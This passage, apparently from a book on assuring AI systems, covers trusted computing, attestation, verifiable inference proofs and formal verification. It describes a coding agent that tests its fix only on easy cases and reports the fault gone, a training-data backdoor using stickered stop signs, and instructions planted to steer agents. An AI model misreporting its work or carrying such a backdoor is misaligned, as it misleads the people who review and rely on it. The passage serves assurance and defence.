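This is partly a difference of degree. Conventional projects rarely had complete requirements either, and engineers can still specify a good deal about a car that contains a classifier, such as that the classifier's answer stay the same when a picture gets slightly darker, or that the car never exceed 50 kilometres an hour in town, whatever the classifier returns. But they cannot state the classifier's most important rule, to recognise stop signs, in one sentence that a proof tool can use, the way they can with the scheduling program's most important rule.

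### Training data as something to trust

Under the test in the 1985 American criteria, the trusted computing base for a sign classifier has to include the training photographs, the people who labelled them and the software that cropped them.

Suppose someone slips a few hundred photographs of stop signs with a small yellow sticker, all labelled as speed-limit signs, into a classifier's training data. The classifier may learn to misread any stop sign with such a sticker. An inspector who reads the training program will find nothing wrong with it, much as readers of Thompson's compiler found nothing wrong with its source code. The usual accuracy test will probably miss the fault too, unless the test photographs include stop signs with yellow stickers.

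Data can produce misleading results even without an attacker. If engineers photograph each sign several times and split the pictures at random, the same sign may appear in both the training and test sets, and the test will partly measure how well the model has memorised that sign. Wing listed several related open research questions: what a particular split of the data guarantees, how much data is enough for a given property, and whether more data makes a model fairer or more robust.

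### Verified parts and unverified wholes

Engineers usually verify a large system by verifying its parts and then showing that the parts' guarantees fit together. The proof about the braking program assumes that the program receives a correct message, but the classifier's guarantee is only a probability that its message is correct, and that probability applies only to photographs like those in D.

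It is easy to combine such figures wrongly by treating errors as independent when they are not. Suppose the classifier is right on 99 per cent of photographs and the car takes 30 as it approaches a sign. If the errors were independent, the chance of getting all 30 wrong would be 0.01 to the power of 30, which is effectively zero. But a sticker on the sign would appear in all 30 photographs, so the classifier may well get every one wrong.

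The parts also affect one another's data. If engineers change the braking program so that the car approaches junctions more slowly, the camera will photograph signs from different distances and angles. The new program may pass all its own checks and still make the classifier's accuracy figure out of date. Wing asked which properties engineers can establish part by part and which belong only to the whole system. She thought decades of research on combining proofs offered a good starting point, but she did not have an answer.

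### Changes in the model and its use

The classifier's inputs can change while its weights stay fixed, for example when a country redesigns its road signs or a carmaker fits a new camera. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the inputs a model was trained or tested on and those it receives in use. The *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists changing data as one way AI risks differ from those of traditional software. Such changes can be large and unexpected, and can affect a system's trustworthiness in ways that are hard to understand.

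The maker may also replace the weights, and all the earlier test results then apply to a different program. Some systems adapt while they are working. Chance and colleagues pointed out that most standards follow a path from requirements through design and implementation to testing, and only then to use. This suits a system that doesn't change after testing. For adaptive systems, they wanted certification to continue during operation, with software that monitors the system's behaviour.

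A monitor has to determine what the right behaviour would have been, which Chance and colleagues listed as an unresolved problem. If a monitor could reliably identify the sign in the photograph, the car could use it in place of the classifier. It is more practical to monitor for consequences, such as hard braking on an empty motorway, or for a mismatch between the classifier's output and a map that shows a stop sign at the junction.

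A change of use can reverse what counts as correct. In Wing's example, a model that recognises cars on the road should give the same answer whether or not a car is dented, but a model that inspects new cars in a factory should detect the dent. Evidence from the road that a model is robust to dents would therefore count against using it in the factory.

### Showing that a system is trustworthy

Executives and officials often answered such worries by calling on developers to "build in trust". In *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*, a paper from the Institute for Defense Analyses, which does research for the US government, Tate (2021) argued that this is impossible. A tailor can build durability into a garment, but trust depends on what other people believe, and different people need different reasons to trust. When American Airlines brought the Boeing 737 Max back into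 service, it announced that the captain's wife and the first officer's mother were on the first flight, which may have reassured passengers but was of no use to a regulator.

Tate defined a system as trustworthy if, when people use it correctly, it dependably does its job well and dependably does nothing undesirable, and if its intended users will dependably use it correctly. A car that drives itself for hours and then suddenly needs its bored driver to take over fails the last condition, even if its software works as designed. Tate also cited AI systems for reading medical images that helped doctors find cancers in controlled experiments but in ordinary practice raised costs without improving detection.

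Tate thought the main obstacle was showing that a system is trustworthy. He thought machine learning was at a stage like early bridge building, when it was often easier to put up a bridge than to find out how much weight it would bear. He called a system *assured* when the relevant authorities have enough justified confidence in it to permit its use in specified contexts. Developers should therefore list who needs convincing, of what claim, by what evidence and to what level of confidence, instead of asking for trust or transparency in general. A city deciding whether to admit self-driving cars might need evidence about stop signs on its own streets, while an insurer might mainly want to know the expected cost of accidents.

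This is a useful discipline, but Tate was rather optimistic about it. He wrote that some systems in development would soon be held back by people's inability to characterise their trustworthiness, rather than by a lack of it. It is hard to see how anyone could know this about a system without first characterising it. He also stressed that methods and software tools for organising the arguments already existed, but a well-organised argument may only make it clearer which evidence is missing.

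A year earlier, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) had proposed that AI developers themselves make *verifiable claims*, which other people can check, and suggested mechanisms to support them. Its contributors included people from OpenAI, several universities and the safety consultancy Adelard. "The classifier misread four of these 10,000 photographs of stop signs, which an outside body chose" is a verifiable claim because somebody else can repeat the count, whereas "We take road safety seriously" gives them nothing to check. A developer can still make only the claims it expects to be confirmed, so outsiders also need a say in what the claims are about.

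### Lists of characteristics

Public bodies have mostly described trustworthy AI by listing its characteristics. The European Commission's expert group, whose position Ryan criticised, published ethics guidelines in 2019. As Chance and colleagues summarise them, AI should be safe, robust, transparent and fair, and people should oversee it and be accountable for it. Its makers should also protect privacy, manage data properly, and consider the good of society and the environment. NIST named seven characteristics in 2023. A trustworthy system does its job reliably, is safe, and can withstand attacks and recover from them. Outsiders can see how it works and who is accountable for it, and people can explain and interpret its output. It also protects privacy, and its makers limit harmful bias.

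The lists largely overlap. NIST has separate headings for whether a system works reliably and whether people can interpret it. The European list has headings for human oversight and for effects on society and the environment, which are not among NIST's seven headings, although NIST's framework discusses harm to society and the planet elsewhere.

Neither list is binding. The European Union's law is its AI Act of 2024, though the guidelines have had some influence, for example on the European aviation safety agency's guidance on machine learning. NIST's framework has always been voluntary, and the institute is now revising it. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. NIST also released a concept note in April 2026 for a version aimed at operators of critical infrastructure, according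 to the project's web page, *AI Risk Management Framework*. Both documents now appear under a new heading on NIST's topic page *Super intelligence* (2017), last changed in September 2026. The heading probably follows from an order that month in which President Trump told federal agencies to use "superintelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", as Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*.

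Critics object that such lists include goals but not the evidence that would show a system had met them. Chance and colleagues found a shortage of standards for judging qualities such as fairness and of methods for measuring them. Assaad, in *What does it mean for AI to be 'trustworthy'?*, complained that European, American, Australian and United Nations policies all promote trustworthy AI without defining trust. A definition would help less than Assaad suggests, because a policy could define trust well and still not specify how many stop signs a classifier may misread or who should count the errors.

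Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, made the more practical criticism that the literature treats each property as a target and barely addresses how organisations manage a set of properties they can only partly achieve. In March and April 2026 they interviewed eighteen senior practitioners. One, an architect of driver-assistance systems, was aiming for a failure rate of one in 100 million hours. Another worked at a government ministry where 94 per cent of staff used generative AI every day while officials were still writing the policies for it. Both could sincerely endorse every item on NIST's list. Bosch and colleagues proposed that what matters is whether an organisation's checks, records and oversight match the authority it gives its AI. They have not yet tested this with quantitative data.

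The lists can still help a team notice what it has missed, such as privacy when it has measured only accuracy. NIST's framework also describes activities for governing, mapping, measuring and managing risks. But because it is meant for every sector and use, each organisation has to choose its own measures and decide what result is good enough.

### Agents that produce their own evidence

All these approaches assume that people do the examining. As *Accountable partial understanding* (Dykstra, October 2026) puts it, security analysis has assumed that people are analysing "an artifact that is not itself a party to the analysis". But agents can now write software, test it, explain it and sometimes approve it.

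Suppose the hospital's scheduling program starts to book two operations in one theatre at once, and the hospital asks a coding agent to repair it. The agent makes the program reject any booking that starts at the same time as another in the same theatre. It tests the change with pairs of bookings that start at the same time, and the tests pass. It then adds a clear note that the fault is gone. Dykstra called evidence of this sort "a polished form of self-attestation". A busy reviewer approves the change, but the program will still accept one operation from nine to eleven and another in the same theatre from ten to twelve.

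People also test their own work and explain their own decisions, and hospitals have always depended on colleagues whose minds they cannot inspect. Dykstra replied that a colleague who signs off a change can be questioned and punished, and works slowly enough for reviewers to keep up. Colleagues also tend to say when they are unsure, whereas current models write about as fluently when they are wrong as when they are right. An outsider can also steer an agent by planting instructions in a document it will read. The point about fluency may weaken as models improve, but even a very accurate agent could produce more changes than anyone can review, and the hospital could not hold it responsible for them.

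Dykstra accepted that nobody will fully understand such systems and asked for *accountable partial understanding*, which has six conditions. For the repaired program, the hospital would have to state what the claim covers and what it assumes. It would need evidence that people can inspect without relying on the agent, a named person or role responsible for accepting that evidence, and a record of what remains unknown. Everyone involved would need information they can act on, and somebody would have to keep all this up to date as the program changes.

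The most important design principle for assurance is that evidence about the work should come from a source independent of the agent that did it. The hospital could run the repaired program against older tests that the agent cannot edit, or ask a second reviewer to try to break it. A second model with the same prompts, tools and data is not enough, because it may well make the same mistake. People must also decide in advance what the agent may do without permission. A reviewer with an "approve" button but no time or evidence is what Dykstra called a "liability sink", someone who takes the blame but cannot prevent the harm.

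An auditor could test these arrangements by changing one of the agent's permissions, or a piece of software the program depends on, and timing how long the hospital's records take to show which claims no longer hold. Dykstra reported no trials of this and described the proposal as a framework, "not a completed method". If the hospital met all six conditions, the reviewer would know that nobody had tested overlapping bookings, but someone would still have to test them.

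## Knowing which system is running

Tests and reviews of a program help a hospital only if the hospital runs the same version that was tested and reviewed. A virus may have altered the program since, or the supplier may have updated it. The problem is worse when the program runs in a distant data centre, because the hospital sees only what comes back over the network.

A group of computer firms founded the Trusted Computing Platform Alliance in October 1999 to build checks of this kind into ordinary hardware. Its successor, the Trusted Computing Group, started in 2003 with 14 member companies. As a working definition, the group calls something trusted when it "always behaves in the expected manner for the intended purpose". People usually credit this wording to a 2004 document, but Martin could not find that document despite many enquiries (*The ten-page introduction to Trusted Computing*,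 2008).

The definition is about predictability, but it does not specify whose expectations count. The phone app AN0M always behaved as the police expected and for the purpose they intended, so it meets the definition for them but not for its users. The word "always" also makes this definition stricter than the 2004 definition of dependability, which allows failures up to an acceptable level.

Graeme Proudler of Hewlett-Packard gave a more useful account, which Martin quotes. It is safe to trust something when:

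1. the user can identify it unambiguously,
2. it operates unhindered, and
3. the user has seen it behave well consistently, or trusts someone who vouches that it does.

Test results, proofs and certificates are evidence that a program behaves well, but they are worthless if a rogue program has replaced it or a virus interferes with it. The group's hardware deals mainly with these two problems.

### Measuring a machine as it starts

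In the late 1990s most people defended their computers with antivirus software. A malicious program with the same privileges could switch that software off, and some attackers had begun to alter the code that runs before the operating system, which antivirus software rarely checked. *Trusted Platform Module Evolution* (Osborn and Challener, 2013) describes the underlying flaw as software's inability to effectively verify itself. The remedy was the *Trusted Platform Module*, or TPM, a small chip with its own memory that software can reach only through a fixed set of commands. It could add no more than a dollar to the price of a computer, so its designers made it passive. It calculates, signs and stores keys on command from software, and never inspects anything on its own.

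The method depends on *hash functions*. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one letter gives a completely different one. Some files must share a hash, because there are more possible files than hashes, but with a good function nobody can find two that do. The early chips used a function called SHA-1, which produces 20-byte hashes. Its designers expected an attacker to need about 2^80 attempts to find two files with the same hash, but by 2013 the estimate had fallen to about 2^61.5. Later versions of the chip therefore let manufacturers change the function.

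In this field, *measuring* a program means hashing it. A computer starts in stages, and in a *measured boot* each stage measures the next and sends the result to the chip before handing over control. The code that measures first is the *root of trust for measurement*. No earlier code measures it, so ideally the manufacturer burns it into the silicon, where nobody can rewrite it. The chip provides a *root of trust for storage*, which guards a secret key that protects other keys, and a *root of trust for reporting*, which guards the key that identifies the chip.

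The chip keeps the measurements in a special register. No program can write a value of its choice there. It can only ask the chip to *extend* the register:

new register = H(old register, measurement)

H is the hash function, applied to the two values joined together. A toy version of H that multiplies the old value by 7, adds the measurement, and keeps the last two digits can show the effect. Suppose the correct measurements are 21 for the firmware (the built-in software that starts the machine), 34 for the boot loader (which loads the operating system) and 58 for the operating system. An intruder alters the boot loader, which changes its measurement to 35.

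| Component | Measurement, intact machine | Register afterwards | Measurement, altered machine | Register afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (power on) | | 00 | | 00 |
| Firmware | 21 | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| Boot loader | 34 | 81 | 35 | 82 |
| Operating system | 58 | 25 | 58 | 32 |

The operating system is the same on both machines, but the register ends at 32 instead of 25 because its value depends on the whole sequence. Once running, the altered boot loader could send the chip a false measurement of the operating system, but it cannot undo the 35 that the firmware sent before the boot loader started. To hide the change, it needs a false measurement that takes the register from 82 to 25. In the toy arithmetic, 51 is easy to find and works. With a modern 256-bit hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find such a measurement.

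An intruder who can rewrite the first piece of code to run defeats the scheme, because that code can report 21, 34 and 58 whatever it loads.

The machine also keeps a list of the measurements, which needs no protection because anyone can repeat the arithmetic to check whether the list produces the value in the register. They can then look for the entry that is wrong.

Measured boot records an alteration but lets the altered program run. In *secure boot*, the machine checks components before starting them and refuses to start any that fail. Martin explains that mobile phones need secure boot for their radio software because a phone that started with faulty radio software could jam the network around it.

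### Reporting the result

A distant computer can ask for the register's value, but malicious software might intercept the request and send back 25. The chip therefore signs its answers. Suppose a doctor's laptop asks to join the hospital's network:

1. The hospital's server sends the laptop a fresh random number.
2. Software on the laptop passes the number to the chip and asks for a *quote*.
3. The chip hashes the random number together with its registers and signs the result with a key that other software cannot read.
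4. The server checks the signature and the random number, compares the registers with the values it accepts, and lets the laptop in or turns it away.

In *remote attestation*, a verifier sends a computer a random number, and the computer returns a quote, which is a signed record of that number and the software it has loaded. Without the random number, a laptop could save a good quote on Monday and send it again on Tuesday after a virus had infected it.

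The signature means little unless the server knows that the key belongs to a genuine chip, so the manufacturer certifies a permanent key in each one. If the chip signed every quote with that key, anybody could track the laptop from one network to another. So the chip creates separate signing keys, and a certification body certifies that each belongs to a genuine chip without revealing which one. That body could still link the keys to the laptop, but an optional, more complex scheme prevents this.

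The registers can also control access to data on the machine itself. Software can *seal* a file by encrypting it so that the chip will decrypt it only when the registers hold chosen values. Microsoft's BitLocker seals the key to a computer's disk this way. If a thief changes the boot loader of a stolen laptop, the registers no longer match and the disk stays locked.

### What a correct report leaves open

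Attestation gives evidence of a machine's identity and configuration. Fisher, McCune and Andrews (2011) pointed out in *Trust and Trusted Computing Platforms* that "we may learn what code was loaded" and still learn nothing about its security properties. For example, the badly repaired scheduling program, which still accepts overlapping operations, has a hash like any other program, so an attestation quote can confirm that the hospital is running exactly that version.

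The measurement is also taken when the program loads, so the register does not change if an attacker later exploits a flaw in the running program. Someone who has the machine in a laboratory may also be able to defeat the chip. Martin concluded that the design is very good at convincing owners that their own machines are untainted, but can never be as good at convincing someone across a network.

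Hashes are hard to use even for identifying software. Two programs can behave identically on every input and still have different hashes. The state of an ordinary PC depends on hundreds of components, which do not always start in the same order, and many of them are updated frequently, so the list of acceptable values is enormous and soon out of date. This may partly explain why few owners used the technology at first. More than 200 million laptops had shipped with a TPM chip by late 2008, but by some estimates owners were using it in only 5 per cent of them. One way round the problem is *late launch*, a processor instruction that puts the machine into a clean state and then measures and starts a single chosen program, so the verifier needs to know only a few values. The Trusted Computing Group says that most business laptops and servers now contain a TPM, and its 2026 specification adds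 signature methods designed to resist quantum computers.

Even when a program has been identified, reading its source code does not fully establish how it will behave, as Thompson (1984) explained in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. His altered compiler inserted a secret password into the login program without leaving a trace in any source code. The trick relies on a technique that compiler writers also use for legitimate purposes. Suppose they want the symbol \v to stand for a character whose code is 11. They write the number 11 into the compiler's source and compile it. The new compiler translates \v correctly, so they can replace the number in the source with \v itself. The number then no longer appears in the source, but each new compiler gets it from the compiler used to build it.

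If the altered compiler were the official one, attestation would correctly report the official hash. Thompson added that he could have chosen an assembler, a loader or the processor's microcode, and that alterations get harder to detect at lower levels. His moral was that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself". Taken literally, this rules out using a computer, since nobody also makes their own processor. His subtitle was milder and suggested that it may matter more to trust the people who wrote the software.

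David A. Wheeler later developed a countermeasure. An inspector compiles the suspect compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler, uses the result to compile the same source again, and compares the output with the official compiler bit by bit. A match means that the official compiler corresponds to its source, provided that the second compiler does not contain a matching alteration. This is a much weaker assumption than the honesty of a single supplier. Every inspection of a computer still relies on some tool or component that the inspector accepts on other grounds, such as who made it or how unlikely it is that two makers planted the same trick.

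### Whom the check serves

Critics have objected to attestation because it provides assurance to someone other than the computer's user. The free-software project GNU argues on its website that trusted computing rarely gives users reason to trust their own software, and mostly lets a third party verify that software on a remote machine obeys the third party instead of the user.

Martin describes how this could happen. A software company could seal its customers' documents so that only its own program can open them, which would tie customers to it more tightly than any secret file format. The maker of an operating system could decide which applications may run. Film and music companies could require a quote from a customer's computer before sending it anything. Martin cites the security engineer Ross Anderson, who argues that such powers could change the economics of software, probably at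 the consumer's expense.

In reply, Martin agreed that all this was possible but denied that it was inevitable. The design has no master key or licensing authority, and each party that receives a quote decides for itself which machines to accept. Vendors who lock customers in would have to offer something worthwhile in return, as iPhone buyers seemed to think Apple did. The protection is also weakest against owners, because they can open the machine's case.

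The point about the market is the weakest of these. A hospital with twenty years of records in one supplier's format cannot easily leave, and a supplier that sealed the records would make leaving even harder. The absence of a master key does not help the hospital, because the supplier decides what its own program will accept. But the mechanism itself favours whoever receives the quote, whether or not that is a large company. When a hospital sends patients' details to a company's AI service, the company owns the machine and the hospital is the remote party that wants to know what is running on it.

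### Signed weights and protected chips

If the hospital runs the model itself, the simplest check is to hash the weights. The maker of the lesion model hashes the file and signs the hash, and the hospital recomputes the hash before loading the file. This detects damage and tampering between the maker and the hospital, but not anything that went wrong before the maker signed. The hash also has to cover more than the weights. The setting that makes the model flag more or fewer lesions and the software that crops the photographs may be in separate files, and a change to either would alter the diagnoses without changing the weights.

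Many customers never have the model file; they send text to a company's servers and get text back. Qu, Sun and colleagues pointed out in *zkGPT* that a provider could save money by secretly running a smaller model than the one it advertises. According to dcolley's online survey *Verifiable AI Inference* (2026), customers' contracts do not usually tie the model on the bill to the weights that actually run.

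*Confidential computing* extends attestation to this case. The processor sets aside a protected area that the machine's operator cannot read or change, measures the program loaded into it, and signs a report. A hospital's software would request the report, compare the hashes of the serving program and the weights with the published ones, and only then send the patient's details, encrypted so that only the program in the protected area can read them. Nvidia's H100 and Blackwell chips, which many AI companies use, support this. dcolley mentions a Tinfoil product that ties a fingerprint of the weights to the chip's report.

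The hospital then relies on the chip's maker instead of the AI company. It also relies on nobody with the right equipment getting physical access to the chip, which is in a building that belongs to the AI company or its landlord. *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a blog post by the company noze, notes that the protection Nvidia declares for the H100 excludes sophisticated physical attacks. This exclusion may be acceptable if the worry is a dishonest employee or a provider cutting costs, but less so if it is a government with a laboratory.

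Protected hardware could also support an *attested audit*. A company may refuse to show its weights to an auditor, and the auditor may refuse to show its test questions to the company in case the company trains the model on them. Both could load their files into a protected area with a scoring program that each has inspected. The chip would sign the score together with hashes of the weights, the questions and the scoring program. An outsider could then be fairly sure that this score came from this model and these questions, though the questions might still be poor. The service that customers use would have to report the same hash of the weights, because the company could otherwise sell a different model from the one audited.

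### Proving that a model produced an answer

Cryptographers offer a check that does not depend on any chip. The company first publishes a *commitment* to its weights, a short value that fixes them much as a hash does. It then sends an answer with a proof that the committed weights produce exactly that answer from the customer's text. The customer can check the proof without a copy of the weights. A proof that also reveals nothing about the weights is called a *zero-knowledge* proof.

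Checking a calculation can take much less computation than repeating it, because a checker can almost always detect a company's false claim that two polynomials are equal by comparing them at one random point. Two different polynomials of degree 100 in one variable have the same value at 100 points at most, so if the checker picks the point at random from 2^124 possibilities, the chance of missing the false claim is at most 100 in 2^124. A proof system turns the multiplications and additions inside a model into claims of this sort, with polynomials in many variables. For other steps, such as exponentials, it looks up values in fixed tables. The company must commit to its figures before it learns the random points, since otherwise it could choose false figures that pass the check at those points.

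Such a proof must refer to an exact calculation, which ordinary AI software does not provide. Chips round their results, so a total can depend on the order of the additions. If each result is rounded to three significant figures, adding 1,000 + 4 + 4 from left to right gives 1,000, because 1,004 rounds down each time. Adding the fours first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A language model adds long lists of numbers in an order that can change with the chip's other work. A small rounding difference can change one word of the output, and every later word depends on that word.

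Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, therefore replaced the model's arithmetic with a version that uses only whole numbers and specifies exactly how to round every result. On one graphics processor, the system took 92.5 seconds to prove the computation on 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words) through all 64 layers of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with about 32 billion weights. Proving took 41 to 50 times as long as running the model and cost 6.4 cents at public prices. Solberg calculates a standard bound of 2^-103, or about one in 10^31, on the chance that a false proof is accepted.

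Earlier systems were far slower, although the figures come from different hardware and text lengths. *DiFR* and *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, both about checking a model's output with less computation, give figures for two of these systems.

| System | Model | Proving time | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| A general-purpose compiler | LLaMA-2-7B | about 2,646 s per token | *DiFR* (2025) |
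| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | 388 s for one inference | *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | Solberg |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion weights | about 111 tokens per second | Solberg |

In 2025, *DiFR* repeated an estimate that zkLLM would need about 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion weights, and called such proofs impractical for production. Proof systems have improved greatly within a year. Anthropic's FlashProve handles a model with more than twelve times as many weights as Solberg's, though that model uses only about 16 billion of its weights for each token. FlashProve hides the weights. Its developers proved the underlying protocol correct in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, but they only tested the programs that implement it.

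The two newest systems, FlashProve and Sable, prove different things. According to Solberg, a FlashProve proof under the default policy checks a single token, the most likely one to follow a given text. It does not check the random choices that most services make among likely words, and an answer that somebody cut short passes as a complete, shorter answer. Sable covers the whole reply, including the random choices and the point where the reply stops. But its proofs are large, at about 135 megabytes for 4,096 tokens, and an observer could work out the model's weights from roughly 19,000 of them. Solberg therefore recommends Sable for models whose weights are already public.

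The whole-number version of the model also differs slightly from the original. Solberg's whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B picked the same next token as the original at 86.3 per cent of positions in a standard text, and was somewhat worse at predicting the text. If a hospital relied on test results for the original, its proofs would be about a model that those tests did not cover, so the whole-number version needs its own tests.

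Checks that need less computation give up some coverage or convenience. The method in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* commits to a record of the whole calculation in about 6 milliseconds, then reveals the values along a path through the network. The customer checks these values in about 12 milliseconds, but each check covers only a small part of the calculation. The proof is about 3.4 megabytes, compared with 183 kilobytes for zkLLM, and includes some of the weights.

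*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey from June 2026, describes one of the commercial systems as early-stage infrastructure and no substitute for ordinary high-volume serving. At 41 times the running time, this is probably still right for a company that would have to prove every answer. But if the company had to commit to all its answers as it gave them, the hospital could later demand proofs of only a few, chosen at random or because it disputed them.

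### Proofs about training

A full *proof of training* would show that the committed weights came from running a stated procedure on stated data. Researchers have produced such proofs for very small models, but proving the training of a large model takes too much computation to be practical. The proof must cover every training step, and each step includes running the model, calculating how to change each weight, and changing it. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a system that needs about 15 minutes to prove one step for a modest image classifier. At that rate, 100,000 steps would take nearly three years.

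Liang and colleagues proved something easier, a model's score on an agreed measure. The auditor and the company first choose the measure, such as how well the model predicts certain texts or how its errors differ between two groups of people. The company then commits to its weights before the auditor chooses the test material. The company runs the model on that material and proves the score without revealing the weights. This order prevents the company from training the model on the test material. For the same reason, the auditor would need new material for the next version. The main operations took 131 seconds to prove for a model with 13 billion weights, and the auditor could check the result in under half a second. These timings are for separate components on texts of 512 tokens, so a complete audit would presumably take longer.

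The "PoT" in *zkLLMPoT* stands for "proof of training", which is misleading because the proof does not cover training. The computation it requires therefore does not depend on how long training lasted, and the proof would be the same if the company had trained the model on stolen patient records.

Even a full proof of training would show only which data were used, not whether they were sound. The road-sign classifier's training photographs included stop signs with yellow stickers, labelled as speed-limit signs. Its maker could prove that the weights came from exactly those photographs by the stated procedure, and the car would still misread a stop sign with a yellow sticker. After an accident, though, the proof would help an investigator who had the photographs, by confirming that they were the right ones to search for the fault.

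### From the hash to the behaviour

The lesion model matched the laboratory on 960 of 1,000 photographs. That result applies only to one set of weights with one group of settings. A matching hash lets the hospital apply the result to the copy on its own machine. Verification mainly connects evidence gathered elsewhere to the system in use, without adding to that evidence. If nobody tested the model on dark skin, even a perfect chain of signatures, quotes and proofs can't show how well it works on dark skin.

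The weights and settings determine the model's answer to any given photograph, but the hospital could have the entire file, not just its hash, and still be unable to tell from the weights which cancers the model will miss. Engineers can read the scheduling program's identified code and reason about bookings that nobody has tried, but they mostly have to run the lesion model to see what it does. The size of the difference between two files also doesn't show how much their diagnoses will differ. Rounding every weight slightly and deliberately changing a few weights both give a new hash, but the rounding may leave nearly every diagnosis the same, while the deliberate change could make the model miss one particular kind of cancer.

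An agent has more parts to identify than its model. Someone could delete the rule against double bookings from the scheduling agent's instructions without changing the hash of the weights, so a useful report would also have to cover the instructions, the surrounding software and the permissions. It could not cover messages that arrive after the report is made, such as one a surgeon sends on Thursday morning, even though the agent will read and act on them.

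## Proving that a system meets its specification

*Formal verification* is mathematical proof that a program, or a mathematical description of it, satisfies a specification. If engineers prove that a hospital's scheduling program meets its specification, the proof also covers bookings that nobody has tried.

An engineer might write the rule against double bookings like this:

For any two different bookings a and b in the same theatre, end(a) ≤ start(b) or end(b) ≤ start(a)

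The proof then shows that no step the program can take breaks the rule. An empty schedule satisfies the rule. When a clerk adds a booking, the program compares it with every existing booking in that theatre and accepts it only if one of the two inequalities holds for each comparison. So if the old schedule satisfied the rule, the new one does too. Deleting a booking cannot create an overlap. If there is no other way to change the schedule, every schedule the program can produce satisfies the rule. A condition that every step preserves is called an *invariant*. If the program also has a "move booking" command that skips the comparison, the proof fails at that command, and the engineer has found a bug.

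In a *machine-checked* proof, a program called a proof assistant checks each step of the argument against the rules of logic. Isabelle and Lean are two widely used proof assistants.

### The seL4 kernel

An operating system's kernel has unlimited access to the hardware, so a fault in it can undermine every other program on the machine. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) described what they believed was the first proof that a complete general-purpose kernel behaves exactly as specified. The kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, and the proof took 200,000 lines in the proof assistant Isabelle.

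The proof connects three descriptions of the kernel. An abstract specification defines the effect of each request a program can make, a more detailed specification adds the data structures and algorithms, and the C code is the kernel itself. Klein and colleagues proved that whenever the C code can move from one state to another, the abstract specification allows a matching move. They assumed nothing about how programs running on the kernel behave, so the theorem covers malicious programs as well as faulty ones. If the proof's assumptions hold, the kernel therefore never crashes or gets stuck in an endless loop.

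Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years, and the proof took about 20. Around nine of those went into tools and libraries that other projects could reuse. The team expected a similar proof for a new kernel to take six person-years. Most of the work in the first stage, which linked the two specifications, was finding and proving invariants, more than 150 in all.

The work also exposed many faults in both the program and its specification. Before the team began checking the C code in earnest, student projects and an attempt to move the kernel to another processor had found 16 defects in it. Verification found another 144. The first stage had already led to about 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in the detailed one, roughly half of them because of bugs in the algorithms or design.

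In 2009 the team assumed that the compiler, the assembly code, the start-up code and the hardware were all correct. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, an automatic tool can now check on some processors that the compiled kernel matches the C code. This check would catch an alteration like the one Thompson hid in a compiler. The project still assumes that a few hundred lines of assembly and about 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct, and that no other device in the machine overwrites the kernel's memory. The proof that secrets do not leak does not cover leaks through timing, where a program learns something from how long an operation takes.

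The seL4 project reports that in more than 15 years of testing and use, nobody has found a case where the verified code departs from its specification. Over the same period, people found small defects in every kind of unverified code in the kernel. A proof should rule out departures from the specification, so the record is mainly evidence that the proof assistant works and that the assumptions usually hold.

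Klein and colleagues accepted a cynic's complaint that a proof that a program meets its specification shows only that the two have the same bugs. They replied that the specification is about a third of the size of the C code and uses simpler concepts, which makes it easier to reason about. The project still tests verified code to check whether the specification describes what its developers intended.

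### Objections to program proofs

Before seL4, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979) that proofs of programs could never be as convincing as proofs in mathematics. Mathematicians come to believe a theorem by reading its proof, explaining it to colleagues, looking for mistakes and using the result in other work, which tends to expose errors. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued that nobody would do this for a proof about a program, because such proofs are long and dull. They added that real programs keep changing and have very complicated specifications.

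"Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" was right that nobody would read proofs about programs for pleasure, and no referee could check 200,000 lines of Isabelle by reading them. But people no longer need to check the individual steps. A proof assistant can check every step with a small core program, which people can examine and reimplement independently. Thousands of users then rely on the same core for unrelated proofs, which is itself a social process. Mathematicians also read proofs to learn why a theorem is true, and a machine check does not replace that, but a hospital with a verified booking system mostly wants to know whether double bookings can happen.

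The complaint about specifications has held up better. An earlier version of *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* opens with the logician J. Barkley Rosser's question of how anyone could show that a precise definition matches a vague intuition. A proof assistant cannot check that the formula for double bookings matches what surgeons mean by a double booking.

The computer scientist Leslie Lamport replied the same year in a *Letter to the Editor*. Commenting later on the letter, he said that De Millo and colleagues had made some excellent observations but drawn wrong conclusions. In his view, they offered a false choice between engineers who ignore verification and enthusiasts who expect far too much of it.

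The philosopher James Fetzer raised a different objection in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). He argued that a proof treats a program as an abstract object, like a triangle in a theorem, whereas a running program is a physical process, and only observation can show how it behaves. Verification specialists protested that they had never claimed otherwise, since they knew their proofs concerned mathematical descriptions of machines.

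Both sides were largely right. The seL4 project accepts that "some bottom level of assumptions about the physical world" always remains, and that engineers must check those assumptions by other means. The proof is useful in practice because it replaces a general worry about thousands of lines of code with a short list of things to check. But the list grows as the claim covers more of what happens outside the computer. For example, a proof that the database never holds two overlapping bookings assumes that the computer works properly, while a proof that two patients never arrive at the same theatre at once would also have to assume that the porters bring each patient to the right theatre at the right time.

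### Robustness around one photograph

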